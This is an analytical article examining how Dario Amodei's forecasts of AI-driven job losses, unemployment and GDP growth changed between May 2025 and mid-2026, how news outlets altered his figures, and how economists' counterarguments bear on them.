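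Amodei stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, and now put this roughly four and a half years away, in mid-2030. That is consistent with his remark on the panel, though Stellar Moments gives only the upper end of his original range of one to five years.

He said more about tax than he had to the Journal. He thought everyone would come to accept the need for "some kind of macroeconomic intervention". He believed wealth inequality relative to GDP had already passed the level of the Gilded Age, the period of great industrial fortunes in the late nineteenth century, mostly for reasons other than AI. He called California's proposed wealth tax "a great start" but "poorly designed", and warned other technology executives that they would face further badly designed laws if they did not think about how to share the gains themselves.

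He also said that Anthropic publishes its own index because government data, though comprehensive, are too slow and not detailed enough. The complaint about detail is stronger, since no official series counts junior office jobs.

### How reports changed the figures

Several outlets reported the Journal interview accurately. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* and the press report on Slashdot give growth of 5% to 10% and unemployment of 10%. Their one small change was to turn Amodei's "five or 10%" into a range, which sounds more like an economist's estimate.

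A larger change appeared two days later in *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026), published by AICV, a group that runs AI workshops in California's Coachella Valley. It reported that Amodei had projected 5–10% growth with 10–20% unemployment. Neither the Journal interview nor the panel contains that unemployment range. The writer most likely combined the growth figure from Davos with the unemployment figure that Axios had published in May. But Amodei gave other interviews that week, including one to CNBC that appeared on 22 January as Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026), and he may have repeated the old range in one of them.

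AICV then warned the valley that its many jobs in hospitality, retail and administration were among those Amodei considered most exposed. This is reasonable for administration, but hotel and restaurant work is largely physical, and Amodei had told Tucker that he expected physical jobs to increase.

Fortune altered Amodei's forecast about office jobs. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, wrote that Amodei "said 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years". This omits "entry-level", as Lichtenberg's article had the previous August, and changes "could" to "would". According to Kahn's article, Amodei also predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but he had said that it might do "most, maybe all" of it. Shontell's article, which Fortune published the same day, reported him as saying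 that software engineers are "six to 12 months from being obsolete". He had given that timeline for AI doing the work, and had told Tucker that engineers would keep their jobs as long as some of the work was left.

The omission may have originated at the panel. Minton Beddoes mentioned the forecast twice, and the first time she clearly said "entry-level". Transcripts differ on the second. The World Economic Forum's has "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", while Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, has "half of all white-collar jobs". In dig.watch's, Amodei interrupts her after "half of all". If he did, listeners had to complete the sentence themselves, and some may have done so wrongly.

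The dig.watch transcript contains an error that reverses Amodei's meaning. It quotes him as saying of the first effects on jobs, "I didn't see it within Anthropic". The other two transcripts have "I even see it", which is the only version that fits the rest of his sentence, where he says he expects Anthropic to need fewer people. The Decoder also understood him this way in *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships*.

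A video of the January Journal interview circulated on 16 May 2026, and the next day the Chinese business site Huxiu republished an article whose original title called it Amodei's "latest" interview. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026) says in brackets that the conversation took place in January. But it begins with Anthropic's position in May, when the company was worth more than $900 billion, so a hasty reader could easily conclude that Amodei had renewed his warning after looking at four more months of employment data. The headline also makes the warning much firmer by stating that AI "will lead to" a new normal of high growth and high unemployment, a combination that Amodei had told Tucker was "not logically inconsistent".

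## The January 2026 essay: why workers might not adapt in time

On 26 January 2026, six days after Davos, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words, on his personal blog. It contains his fullest explanation of why people who lose their work to AI might not find other work. The essay covers five kinds of danger from "powerful AI", and jobs come under the fourth, economic disruption. By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He saw "a decent chance" of such AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

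### How the essay restates the forecast

Amodei recalls predicting in 2025 that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. The share and timeframe match the Axios article, but Axios wrote of AI wiping out the jobs. Later in the essay, Amodei describes the jobs as "being disrupted", and he writes in a footnote that AI "will disrupt" them. The forecast would be judged very differently depending on the verb. A bank that keeps all its junior analysts but has them spend the day checking Claude's work has disrupted their jobs without displacing anybody. Amodei doesn't comment on the change and probably treats the words as equivalent.

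Amodei said "disrupt" again on NBC the next day, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on AI's Adolescence* (2026), and added that there was no guarantee that "we can create jobs faster than we destroy them". Kahn (2026) used a stronger verb in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, writing that half of the jobs would be "eliminated", although he wrote "displace" a few lines later. He also reported that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, whereas Amodei wrote only that there was a decent chance of this.

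The essay repeats Amodei's suggestion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, that sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. That is double the "five or 10%" he had mentioned to the Wall Street Journal six days earlier. The essay gives no unemployment rate. Amodei asks whether AI could cause "mass unemployment" and fears an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'", but he doesn't estimate how many people would belong to it. He gives reasons to expect displacement but doesn't show how it would lead to 10% or 20% unemployment.

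Amodei's stated confidence varies within the essay. Near the beginning, he wrote that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". In the part on jobs, he said he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the pattern of earlier technologies. He agreed, as at Davos, that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

### The lump-of-labour objection

Amodei writes that some critics had assumed he was falling for the "lump of labour" fallacy and treating every job lost to a machine as lost for good. One was Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours automation. About a week after the Axios interview appeared, he replied in the Wall Street Journal with *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* (Atkinson, 2025). He recalls the tens of thousands of men and boys who once set up the pins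 in bowling alleys, and the elevator operators who almost entirely disappeared after automatic controls came in. Whole occupations vanished, he writes, but automation never caused lasting mass unemployment.

In the mechanism he describes, a machine lets a company produce the same thing with less labour, and the saving goes into higher wages, higher profits or lower prices. Whoever receives the saving spends it, which creates jobs elsewhere. Atkinson (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, expects most of these jobs to be in occupations that already exist, such as personal training. Over longer periods, new occupations have mattered more. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that about 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

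Atkinson also writes that American employers fire or lay off about 20 million people a year, so the "AI job apocalypse" would amount to about six weeks of normal turnover. Six weeks of turnover is about 2.3 million people. His comparison assumes that new jobs will replace the ones AI removes, which Amodei doubts. In an ordinary year, most people who lose a job move into another that someone has vacated or created. If AI removed 2.3 million jobs and nothing replaced them, there would be 2.3 million fewer jobs to move into.

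His think tank, ITIF, later published *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), which cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of displaced workers. About 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and the share was 74.5% among those aged 25 to 54. The survey is weak evidence about the people in Amodei's forecast, because few entry-level workers have held a job for three years and graduates who can't find a first job haven't lost one.

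In ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), Atkinson offered to bet $100 that the United States would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. Amodei could still be right if Atkinson won, because senior jobs might increase while junior ones disappear, and because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

The two men disagree more about AI than about economics. Atkinson sees no reason to expect human-level AI soon, if ever, and thinks that with luck AI might raise productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to 3%. But in ITIF's *Why America Must Embrace Job-Killing Technology* (2025), he says nothing would make him happier than to see half of American jobs automated over the next decade or so, though he concedes that the country's help for displaced workers "needs serious improvement".

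Amodei accepts the economic history. He returns to his farming example from Davos and adds the intermediate stages. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, and then threshing machines took over parts of the job while farmers did more of the rest. (Fortune (2026) reports that he put more weight on this middle stage in May 2026.) Most people left for other work only when combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything. Amodei writes that there is "no fixed 'lump of labor'", so the charge of fallacy does not apply to him. He has to show instead that workers will fail to move to other work or will move too late.

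### Why AI might be different

Amodei argues that workers might not adapt in time partly because AI is improving so quickly. He writes that in two years (three, elsewhere in the essay) AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. A student who began a four-year computing degree in 2022 would graduate to find AI doing much of what she had trained for. Farming families, by contrast, had generations to move into other work. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent a recovery. Workers also have to keep up with the speed at which employers adopt AI, which may be much slower than the speed at which AI companies improve it.

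Amodei also argues that the breadth of AI's abilities could make it harder for workers to switch fields, developing the "cognitive waterline" argument he had made to Bloomberg. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so an economics graduate who can't find a job in banking could normally apply to a consultancy or a law school, but not if AI takes over all three kinds of work at once. Amodei adds that AI will also be good at whatever new jobs automation creates, because it is becoming "a general labor substitute for humans".

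This is Amodei's main answer to Atkinson. ITIF argues that displaced workers will cope because many skills transfer easily between industries. But if a graduate can take her skills from banking to consulting, a model that has learned her job can apply those skills in consulting too. Spending would still create new work, as Atkinson says, but employers could give that work to AI. How much of it AI could do depends on future capabilities, and nobody can test a model on jobs that do not exist yet.

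The speed of AI progress and the breadth of AI's abilities lead to different problems, which the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson distinguish in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). In one of their scenarios, new work appears, and society's main problem is moving people into it from their old work. In the other, machines make human expertise economically worthless, and the problem is keeping a democracy stable when most adults can no longer earn much. Speed is a reason to expect only the first scenario, while breadth, if complete, is a reason to expect the second. Amodei moves between the two, but his forecast for 2030 depends only on the first.

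In Amodei's view, AI is overtaking the least able workers first and then progressively more able ones. In programming, Anthropic's models went from "a mediocre coder" to "a strong coder" to "a very strong coder". An elevator operator who lost her job could learn another trade, but a weak programmer who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI has already passed her level there too. Amodei thinks intellectual ability is much harder to change than a trade, which is why he worries about an "underclass".

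The argument that AI will displace people by ability fits poorly with the forecast about entry-level jobs. Entry-level workers are inexperienced but not necessarily less able, and a first-year analyst at an investment bank may be among the most able people her age. If AI displaces people by ability, many of those who lose their jobs will be middle-aged employees of average talent, and many gifted graduates will be safe for a while. To reconcile the two, Amodei would have to add that inexperience makes a worker as easy to replace as low ability does.

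Machines that take over a job usually leave gaps for people to fill, but Amodei argues that with AI these gaps close quickly. If a machine makes widgets, for example, a worker may still have to load the raw material. Even if loading takes only 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, she can now help to make 100 times as many, and she keeps her job. AI companies, however, measure what a model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. Early image models drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for a permanent limit of the technology. Amodei says that companies fix nearly every such weakness, often within months.

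Training can correct some of AI's gaps, such as misdrawn hands, but others have nothing to do with the quality of the work. An accounting firm needs someone to sign the audit and answer for it in court, and a more accurate model does not change that unless the law changes too. Wages depend heavily on how many such gaps remain. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers should hope for AI to be far better than people at the jobs it takes over. The prices of what AI produces would then fall steeply, and the tasks that still needed people would become the bottleneck, so those people could charge more. The argument assumes that AI progresses unevenly. Amodei expects AI to fill in the gaps, and if he is right, those workers would lose their advantage too.

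### Slow adoption, physical work and the human touch

Amodei then answers four objections. The first is that companies will be slow to adopt AI. He replies, as he had at Davos, that his range of up to five years already allows for this, but he doubts that companies will be as slow as people predict. He argues that start-ups will help them adopt AI or will take their customers while employing far fewer people.

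He is right that delay does not protect workers, but his own record suggests that the delay may be long. In early 2025, according to Kahn, Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other companies the share was about 20–40%, and programmers are unusually quick to adopt new software. If a typical insurance company takes fifteen years to adopt AI, many of its employees will have retired by then, and students will have had time to choose other careers.

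A second objection is that people will move to physical work. At Davos Amodei had expected more jobs in the physical world, but in the essay he is "not sure how safe this is". Machines already do much of the work in factories and will soon do much of the driving, and he expects powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them. This answer depends almost entirely on things machines cannot do yet. Atkinson lists plumbers, stonemasons, police officers and flight attendants among those whose work will remain, and thinks that even a self-driving school bus will need an adult on board to watch the children. Amodei also argues that, even without robots, losing only the office jobs would be an unprecedented shock. That is true if the losses are as fast as he says, because a 24-year-old paralegal cannot become a plumber in a few months.

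Amodei is less sure about jobs in which customers want a human. He points out that companies already use AI widely for customer service and that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found Claude better than her care providers at both bedside manner and diagnosis. One relative's experience with his own company's product is weak evidence. His better argument is that people may well insist on a human nurse or priest, but these jobs would have to employ nearly everyone displaced by AI to prevent mass unemployment.

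### Comparative advantage

Some economists think that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo first formalised in 1817, as Econlib notes. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending its time on that task. Suppose there is only enough computing power to run one AI, which can work either as a doctor or as an engineer, and that an hour's work is worth the following:

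| | As a doctor | As an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human | $200 | $50 |

In one example, an AI produces $1,000 an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an engineer, while a human produces $200 as a doctor and $50 as an engineer. The AI is better at both jobs, but together they produce $2,200 an hour if the human sees the patients and only $1,050 if the AI does. This is because the AI gives up $2,000 worth of engineering for each hour of medicine, while the human gives up only $50 worth. The $50 is an added assumption, and the other three hourly figures come from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion.

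The example works because the AI is scarce. If computing power became so plentiful that anyone could hire an AI doctor for $10 an hour, and one hour with the AI were worth five with the human, nobody would pay the human more than $2 an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she could not live on that wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point in general terms. Under comparative advantage, both sides gain from trade, but the weaker side may not gain enough to buy food. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years.

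Amodei argues that the logic of comparative advantage "starts to break down" if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could then outweigh the gain from trading with them. If a clinic has to spend $5 an hour on scheduling and insuring a doctor whose work is worth $2 an hour, it won't hire her even if she works for free.

Noahpinion replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for computing power, so AI always has something more valuable to do than see patients. Noahpinion doesn't claim that this guarantees good jobs. This effect protects people only if AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. If AI and people compete for energy or land, the owners of AI could outbid everyone else, much as motor vehicles displaced horses.

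Amodei is right that comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage. Whether wages would collapse depends on how plentiful computing power becomes, and a forecast about junior office jobs requires far less than an AI thousands of times more productive than people. Even if wages did collapse, a doctor earning $2 an hour would still count as employed. The unemployment rate would rise only if minimum-wage laws prohibited such jobs, or if people kept looking for something better.

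For the years to 2030, a concession by Noah Smith in his blog Noahpinion matters more. Even in his optimistic scenario, workers might not adapt in time, because people are slow to retrain and comparative advantage could shift quickly. He imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then being moved to more valuable work. Human doctors would be needed again, but the medical schools would have withered by then.

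### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's first remedy is better data on job displacement, including data from Anthropic's own Economic Index. Second, AI companies could steer their customers towards "innovation", which means doing more with the same number of people, rather than doing the same work with fewer. He admits that any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both. Third, employers should find new roles for staff whose work AI takes over. He thinks that in the long run rich companies might even keep paying people who no longer contribute anything of economic value.

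He also wants the wealthy to give more away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. Finally, he calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He doesn't give a rate, although in May 2025 he suggested 3% of AI revenue. As in the Bloomberg interview, he warns the rich that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

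Kahn found these proposals more newsworthy than the warnings. Amodei describes them as ways to gain time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything". Reassigning staff, or continuing to pay them, would not help a graduate whom nobody had hired. She would have to rely on philanthropy or on whatever the government did with the tax.

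## The May 2025 and Davos statements compared

The table puts the May 2025 forecast beside Amodei's three main statements of January 2026. A dash means that he gave no figure.

| Statement | Share of jobs lost | Unemployment rate | GDP growth | Time horizon | Quoted or paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios interview, 28 May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 10–20% | 10% a year | One to five years | Paraphrase, apart from a quotation pairing 10% growth with 20% of people without jobs |
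| Wall Street Journal interview, 20 January 2026 | – | 10% | "Five or 10%" | – | Quotation |
| World Economic Forum panel, 20 January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | – | – | One to five years | Quotation for the time horizon; the share is in the moderator's words |
| Essay, 26 January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | – | 10–20% a year | One to five years | Amodei's own writing |

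Only the Axios article gives both a share of jobs and an unemployment rate. In January, Amodei gave the rate to the Journal and discussed the share on the panel and in the essay, so it is unclear whether he still thought that losing half of these jobs would come with unemployment of 10–20%.

### Jobs, unemployment and growth

The predicted share of jobs was the same in both statements. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei made the same prediction on stage at Davos, which is right in substance, although the moderator recited it and he only agreed. In the essay, published six days later, Amodei recalls having predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, "even as it accelerates economic growth". This clarifies that he meant the time horizon in the Axios sentence to apply to the jobs.

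Amodei's summary of the forecast oddly omits the unemployment rate, although the 10–20% range was one of the two claims that had made the warning famous. He may have thought of the range as the reporters' figure, or he may have been writing only about jobs. He does not attach a date to an unemployment rate in his own words in any of the four statements.

Amodei's forecast of the unemployment rate went from 10–20% in May 2025 to 10% at Davos, the bottom of the earlier range. In the labour force of January 2026, 10% would be about 17 million unemployed people and 20% about 34 million. The machine transcript that Chiang reproduces reads "10 10% unemployment", which could be a stammer or the start of a range that Amodei abandoned. A stammer is more likely, because he repeats words throughout the interview. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and*,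 which quotes from a video clip of the interview, also gives 10%.

His growth figures varied more than his unemployment figures. He spoke of 10% a year in May 2025 and "five or 10%" at Davos. Later in the Journal interview he referred to "the 10% GDP growth", and in the essay six days later he repeated an older suggestion that growth of 10–20% might be possible. That range is the same as the one in his well-known unemployment forecast, but here it refers to growth. He probably uses such numbers to convey a rough scale rather than to revise his forecast, which is a reason for caution about the change in the unemployment figure too.

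### When the forecast period ends

In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the panel, Amodei first counts his one to five years from "six months ago" and soon repeats the range without a starting point. Most listeners would count the second range from that day, which makes the deadline six months later.

| Counted from | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Axios interview, 28 May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2030 |
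| "Six months ago", taken literally | July 2026 | July 2030 |
| Davos panel, 20 January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2031 |

An eight-month shift in the end of the forecast period hardly matters for a forecast this loose, but the same shift in the start is more of a problem. Someone who looked for the job losses in the autumn of 2026 and found none would be checking several months into the period if it is counted from May 2025, but before it had begun if it is counted from Davos. Even counting from May 2025, an absence of losses in 2026 would not refute the forecast, since half of the jobs could still go in the fifth year.

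Keeping the original deadline makes the forecast slightly bolder than it was in May 2025. Amodei accepted that AI had had almost no effect on employment by January 2026, so the same losses would have to occur within 52 months instead of 60. Counting from January 2026 instead would restore the full 60 months.

The forecast's starting date is unclear from the essay. Amodei describes the forecast in one place as something he predicted in 2025 and in another as "my prediction", in the present tense. In its report on the essay, Axios quoted a version from a footnote, that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years, and presented it as one of his current warnings. A reader of that report would naturally put the deadline at January 2031. May 2030 is still the fairer deadline for the job losses, because it follows from the version he expressly said he would stick with. The 10%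 unemployment rate has no deadline, whichever starting date is used.

The earlier stages of Amodei's timetable changed little. In May 2025 he thought companies might move from using AI to assist workers to using it to replace them by roughly the middle of 2027. At Davos he thought a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work by January 2027 at the latest. The first estimate is about companies in general and the second is about what a model can do in one profession, but they are roughly consistent, since the ability would arrive a little before its widespread use.

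### What was new in the reasoning

The combination of high growth and high unemployment made headlines in January, but Amodei had described it to Axios eight months earlier, with 10% growth and 20% of people out of work. In the Journal interview, he again spoke of curing cancer and again thought growth might balance the budget, and the only clear change was in his unemployment figure.

He spoke about the combination more firmly in January. The Axios reporters had called it one "very possible scenario". At Davos he called it the "signature" of AI and said the technology was "going to take us" to that kind of world, although he still put "potentially" before the unemployment. He also stressed that it had almost no historical precedent, which he had not done in the remarks that Axios quoted.

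At Davos, Amodei supported his earlier forecast with newer evidence. In May 2025 he had relied on a comparison between AI models and college students, and on the split between people who used Claude for help with a task and those who had it do the whole task. By January 2026 he could point to his own engineers. Stellar Moments reports that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had not written a line of code in two months, because Claude wrote all of it and people edited and reviewed the result. This is better evidence than the comparison with students, which was only an impression of how clever the models seemed, because it describes a model doing a large part of a skilled job in a company that depended on the result.

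The example of the head of Claude Code comes from a very unusual workplace. Someone in that job has every reason to use the product and knows better than almost anyone how to get good work out of it. The example also provides little evidence about the unemployment rate, though it makes the loss of junior programming jobs more believable.

Amodei also had some evidence of adoption outside Anthropic. He told both the Journal and the Forum that the company's revenue had risen from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. That $10 billion is about 0.03% of US GDP, and part of it came from abroad. The figures show that adoption was growing fast from a very low level, but they don't measure how much of the economy's work AI had taken over.

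His account of how employers would behave also seems to have changed, though less than it first appears. In the Axios article they replace people "almost overnight", and in January they adopt AI slowly. However, "almost overnight" was the reporters' phrase, and Amodei says his range already allowed for delay.

### Did he lower the forecast?

Amodei's other remarks in January, as well as the smaller number, support the case that he lowered his forecast. He talked about slow adoption, called the labour market adaptable and expected more jobs in the physical world. Each of these is a reason to expect less unemployment from the same loss of office jobs. If adoption is slow, for example, the losses are spread over several years, and many of the people who lose their jobs in the first year will have found other work by the third. Unemployment then never climbs as high as it would if employers dismissed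 half of their junior office staff at once. Someone who had come to give these reasons more weight might keep "half of entry-level jobs" but lower the unemployment forecast from 20% to 10%.

Comparing only his quoted words makes the drop look larger. In May 2025 he described 10% growth with 20% of people out of work, and at Davos he described 5% or 10% growth with half that unemployment, 10%. These two statements are the natural ones to compare because both are examples in his own words and he gave no date for either.

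But Amodei never said that he had changed his mind, and his essay six days later suggests that he had not. In it he warns that the short-term shock "will be unprecedented in size". Unemployment of 10% would not be unprecedented, because the United States reached it in the early 1980s and again in 2009. He may, however, have meant the number of jobs affected rather than the unemployment rate. He had also become less confident about physical work, writing that he was "not sure how safe this is".

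A journalist who later traced Amodei's statements also saw no retreat in January. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that Amodei "doubled down" that month and moderated his position only in May 2026. But Lichtenberg bases this on the essay and does not discuss the 10% figure from Davos.

### Did he keep it and mention only part of it?

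Ten per cent lies within the range of 10–20%, so Amodei could have said it without revising his earlier forecast. He also had a good reason to choose the low end. He was trying to persuade an audience that rapid growth and high unemployment can occur together, and a listener who doubts that 10% unemployment could accompany a boom will also doubt 20%. On this reading, he named the smallest figure that made his point, just as he offered 5% growth as an alternative to 10%.

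Two accounts from that week support this, as both report that he gave the old range at Davos. One is AICV's summary, which appeared on 22 January. The other is TBPN Digest (2026), a site that summarises a technology talk show. Its page for 20 January reports that he expected unemployment of 10 to 20% alongside 10% growth. If he said this on the same day as the Journal interview, he had not abandoned the range.

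Amodei most likely gave the unemployment rate in his interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait. TBPN Digest's page is mainly about his comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes that comparison from the interview. He also made the comparison on the Forum panel, but gave no unemployment rate there.

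Neither account is strong evidence that Amodei gave the range from Axios at Davos. Both paraphrase him, and by January the range was so well known that a summariser could easily have supplied it from memory. AICV also describes a proposal for a federal transparency standard, which did not come up in the Journal interview, so it evidently draws on other material, some of which may be older. A recording of him giving the range at Davos would be far stronger evidence.

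Amodei's remark on the Davos panel that he had "about the same view" is weak evidence that he still expected the unemployment rate he had forecast in May 2025, because Minton Beddoes had asked only about the timing of the job losses. He could have given the same answer with a lower rate in mind, or with no particular rate in mind.

### Or are the numbers different kinds of claim?

Ranking the two numbers may be a mistake. The Axios sentence is about what could happen to unemployment by a certain date. At Davos, Amodei gave an example of two conditions that can exist together, which reveals very little about the unemployment rate he expected.

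The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, pointed out that Amodei's essay says powerful AI "could" arrive within one or two years, not that it probably will. He worried that Amodei had been "less careful" elsewhere in the previous two weeks, a period that probably includes Davos, and that people would hold Amodei to a prediction he had not quite made. That comment was about the arrival of powerful AI, but people can misread unemployment figures in the same way. Someone who hears "10% unemployment" from the head of an AI company will tend to remember it as his forecast, even if he said only that it could happen.

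The difference between the two claims is easy to exaggerate. The Axios sentence also describes a possibility, since it says AI "could" raise unemployment. At Davos, Amodei had just called the combination the technology's "signature", so his 10% was an example of something he thought might really happen, not just something logically possible. The numbers differ in that only the Axios figure has a date. The undated 10% could be the peak he expected by 2030, a stage on the way to 20%, or an average over some longer period.

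The wording best fits the view that the May 2025 and Davos figures cannot be ranked. Amodei may well have still had the earlier range in mind, and the report in TBPN Digest makes that slightly more likely than a deliberate reduction. The claim that he lowered his forecast needs the most outside evidence, because it requires reading an example as an estimate and assuming a change of mind that he never mentioned.

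Amodei could settle whether he lowered his forecast by saying how high he expects the official US unemployment rate to go before the end of May 2030, and how likely he thinks it is to pass 10% and 20%, assuming the government does nothing new. He would also have to say what he would have answered in May 2025. If, for example, he put the chance of passing 20% at one in four then and at one in ten by January 2026, he lowered his forecast, even though 10–20% might still describe the outcomes he had in mind. If the chances were the same, he kept it. He might also reply that he never had such probabilities, in which case there was no precise forecast to lower. Neither Minton Beddoes nor Emma Tucker of the Journal asked him for these estimates.

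## May to December 2026: new arguments about the same job losses

On 5 May 2026, Amodei gave a reason why people might keep their jobs even after AI had taken over most of the work. He was on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok.

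### How 10% of a job could become a whole job

Amodei drew on two older ideas, Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law comes from computer science and concerns how far the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. For a job that AI partly takes over, it can be written as:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours for a contract, nine to draft it and one to negotiate it. Even if AI drafts instantly, each contract still takes her an hour to negotiate, so she can finish at most ten in the time that one used to take. If she also needs an hour to check each draft, she can finish only five.

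The limit rises steeply as her share of the work shrinks. If AI did 99% of the work, she could finish a hundred contracts, but if it did 100%, nobody would need her. Workers can therefore rely on this argument only while AI leaves them something to do.

Amdahl's law explains why the lawyer can produce more, but Amodei needs the Jevons paradox to explain why anyone would buy the extra work. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that his country burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Similarly, cheaper contracts might attract clients who used to do without a lawyer.

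If AI costs almost nothing and competition forces law firms to pass on the whole saving, the price of a contract falls by 90%. If clients then buy ten times as many contracts, they spend as much as before and firms need as many lawyers as before. If they buy three times as many, firms need 30 lawyers for every 100 they used to employ. Employment grows, as coal use did, only if clients buy more than ten times as many. Demand for software could conceivably grow that much, but a company that needs one audit a year will not buy ten because the price has fallen.

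In the remarks Lichtenberg quotes, Amodei gives no evidence that demand would grow this much. Tawil, who placed him among "the alarmed" in the debate about AI and jobs, treats two questions as dividing the camps. One is how strong and how fast job creation will be. The other is how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and Amodei had not changed his mind about that.

Amodei had also made much of the argument before. At Davos he had accepted that someone who does only 10% of the work still has a job, but he said this would not last. In May he put the hopeful part first and gave speed as a different reason for doubt. He said AI is "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining a system more than usual might produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption".

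Lichtenberg considers this a serious qualification, because new demand takes time to appear and workers take time to retrain. He gives the example of cash machines, which did not eliminate bank tellers at once, though the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades. He also points out that growing demand for legal services could benefit partners at large firms and still harm first-year associates, because AI can do their document review. This matters for the forecast of May 2025, because if the 90% that AI takes over is mostly junior work, half of the entry-level posts could disappear while the number of lawyers holds steady. The people who would have filled those posts could then become unemployed even during a boom in legal work.

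Amodei said that companies can choose between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". He and Dimon both supported government-funded retraining and some form of wage support. Dimon's model was US aid to workers who lost their jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement, though he conceded that it had not worked, because the benefits were too hard to get.

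### The June essay: "an intrinsic property of the technology"

A month later, Amodei returned to lasting job losses in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that there is "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone does to prevent it. He added that such loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI reproduces human thinking so broadly.

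"Intrinsic" means that the losses would result from what the models can do, not from careless employers or a bad year for the economy. A model that can do most mental work can do it for any employer, including one that would rather keep its staff. But Amodei hedges the claim twice, with "decent possibility" and "may". *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, kept "may" but translated "a decent possibility" with a phrase closer to "very likely".

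The essay gives no unemployment rate and does not repeat the forecast about entry-level jobs. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology". He had expressed almost the same reservation beside Dimon, so his view changed less between May and June than one would think from the headlines. The word "enduring" makes the claim stronger, however, because it depends on the breadth of AI's abilities as well as on its pace.

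He also denies wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and says he warns of job losses so that governments and companies can prepare. He writes that Anthropic always tries to help its customers do more with their existing staff. This is hard to check, because only the customers know what they do with the time they save.

His proposals are more detailed than those he made in January, and he presents them mainly as ways to buy time:

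- **Measurement.** Governments should collect much better data on displacement, because they have access to information that Anthropic lacks.
- **Incentives to keep people in work.** These include tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and wage insurance. Wage insurance pays a displaced worker the difference between her old salary and a lower new one, so that she has a reason to start a new career early.
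- **Long-term income support.** If demand for labour falls permanently, a large part of the labour force may need something like a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

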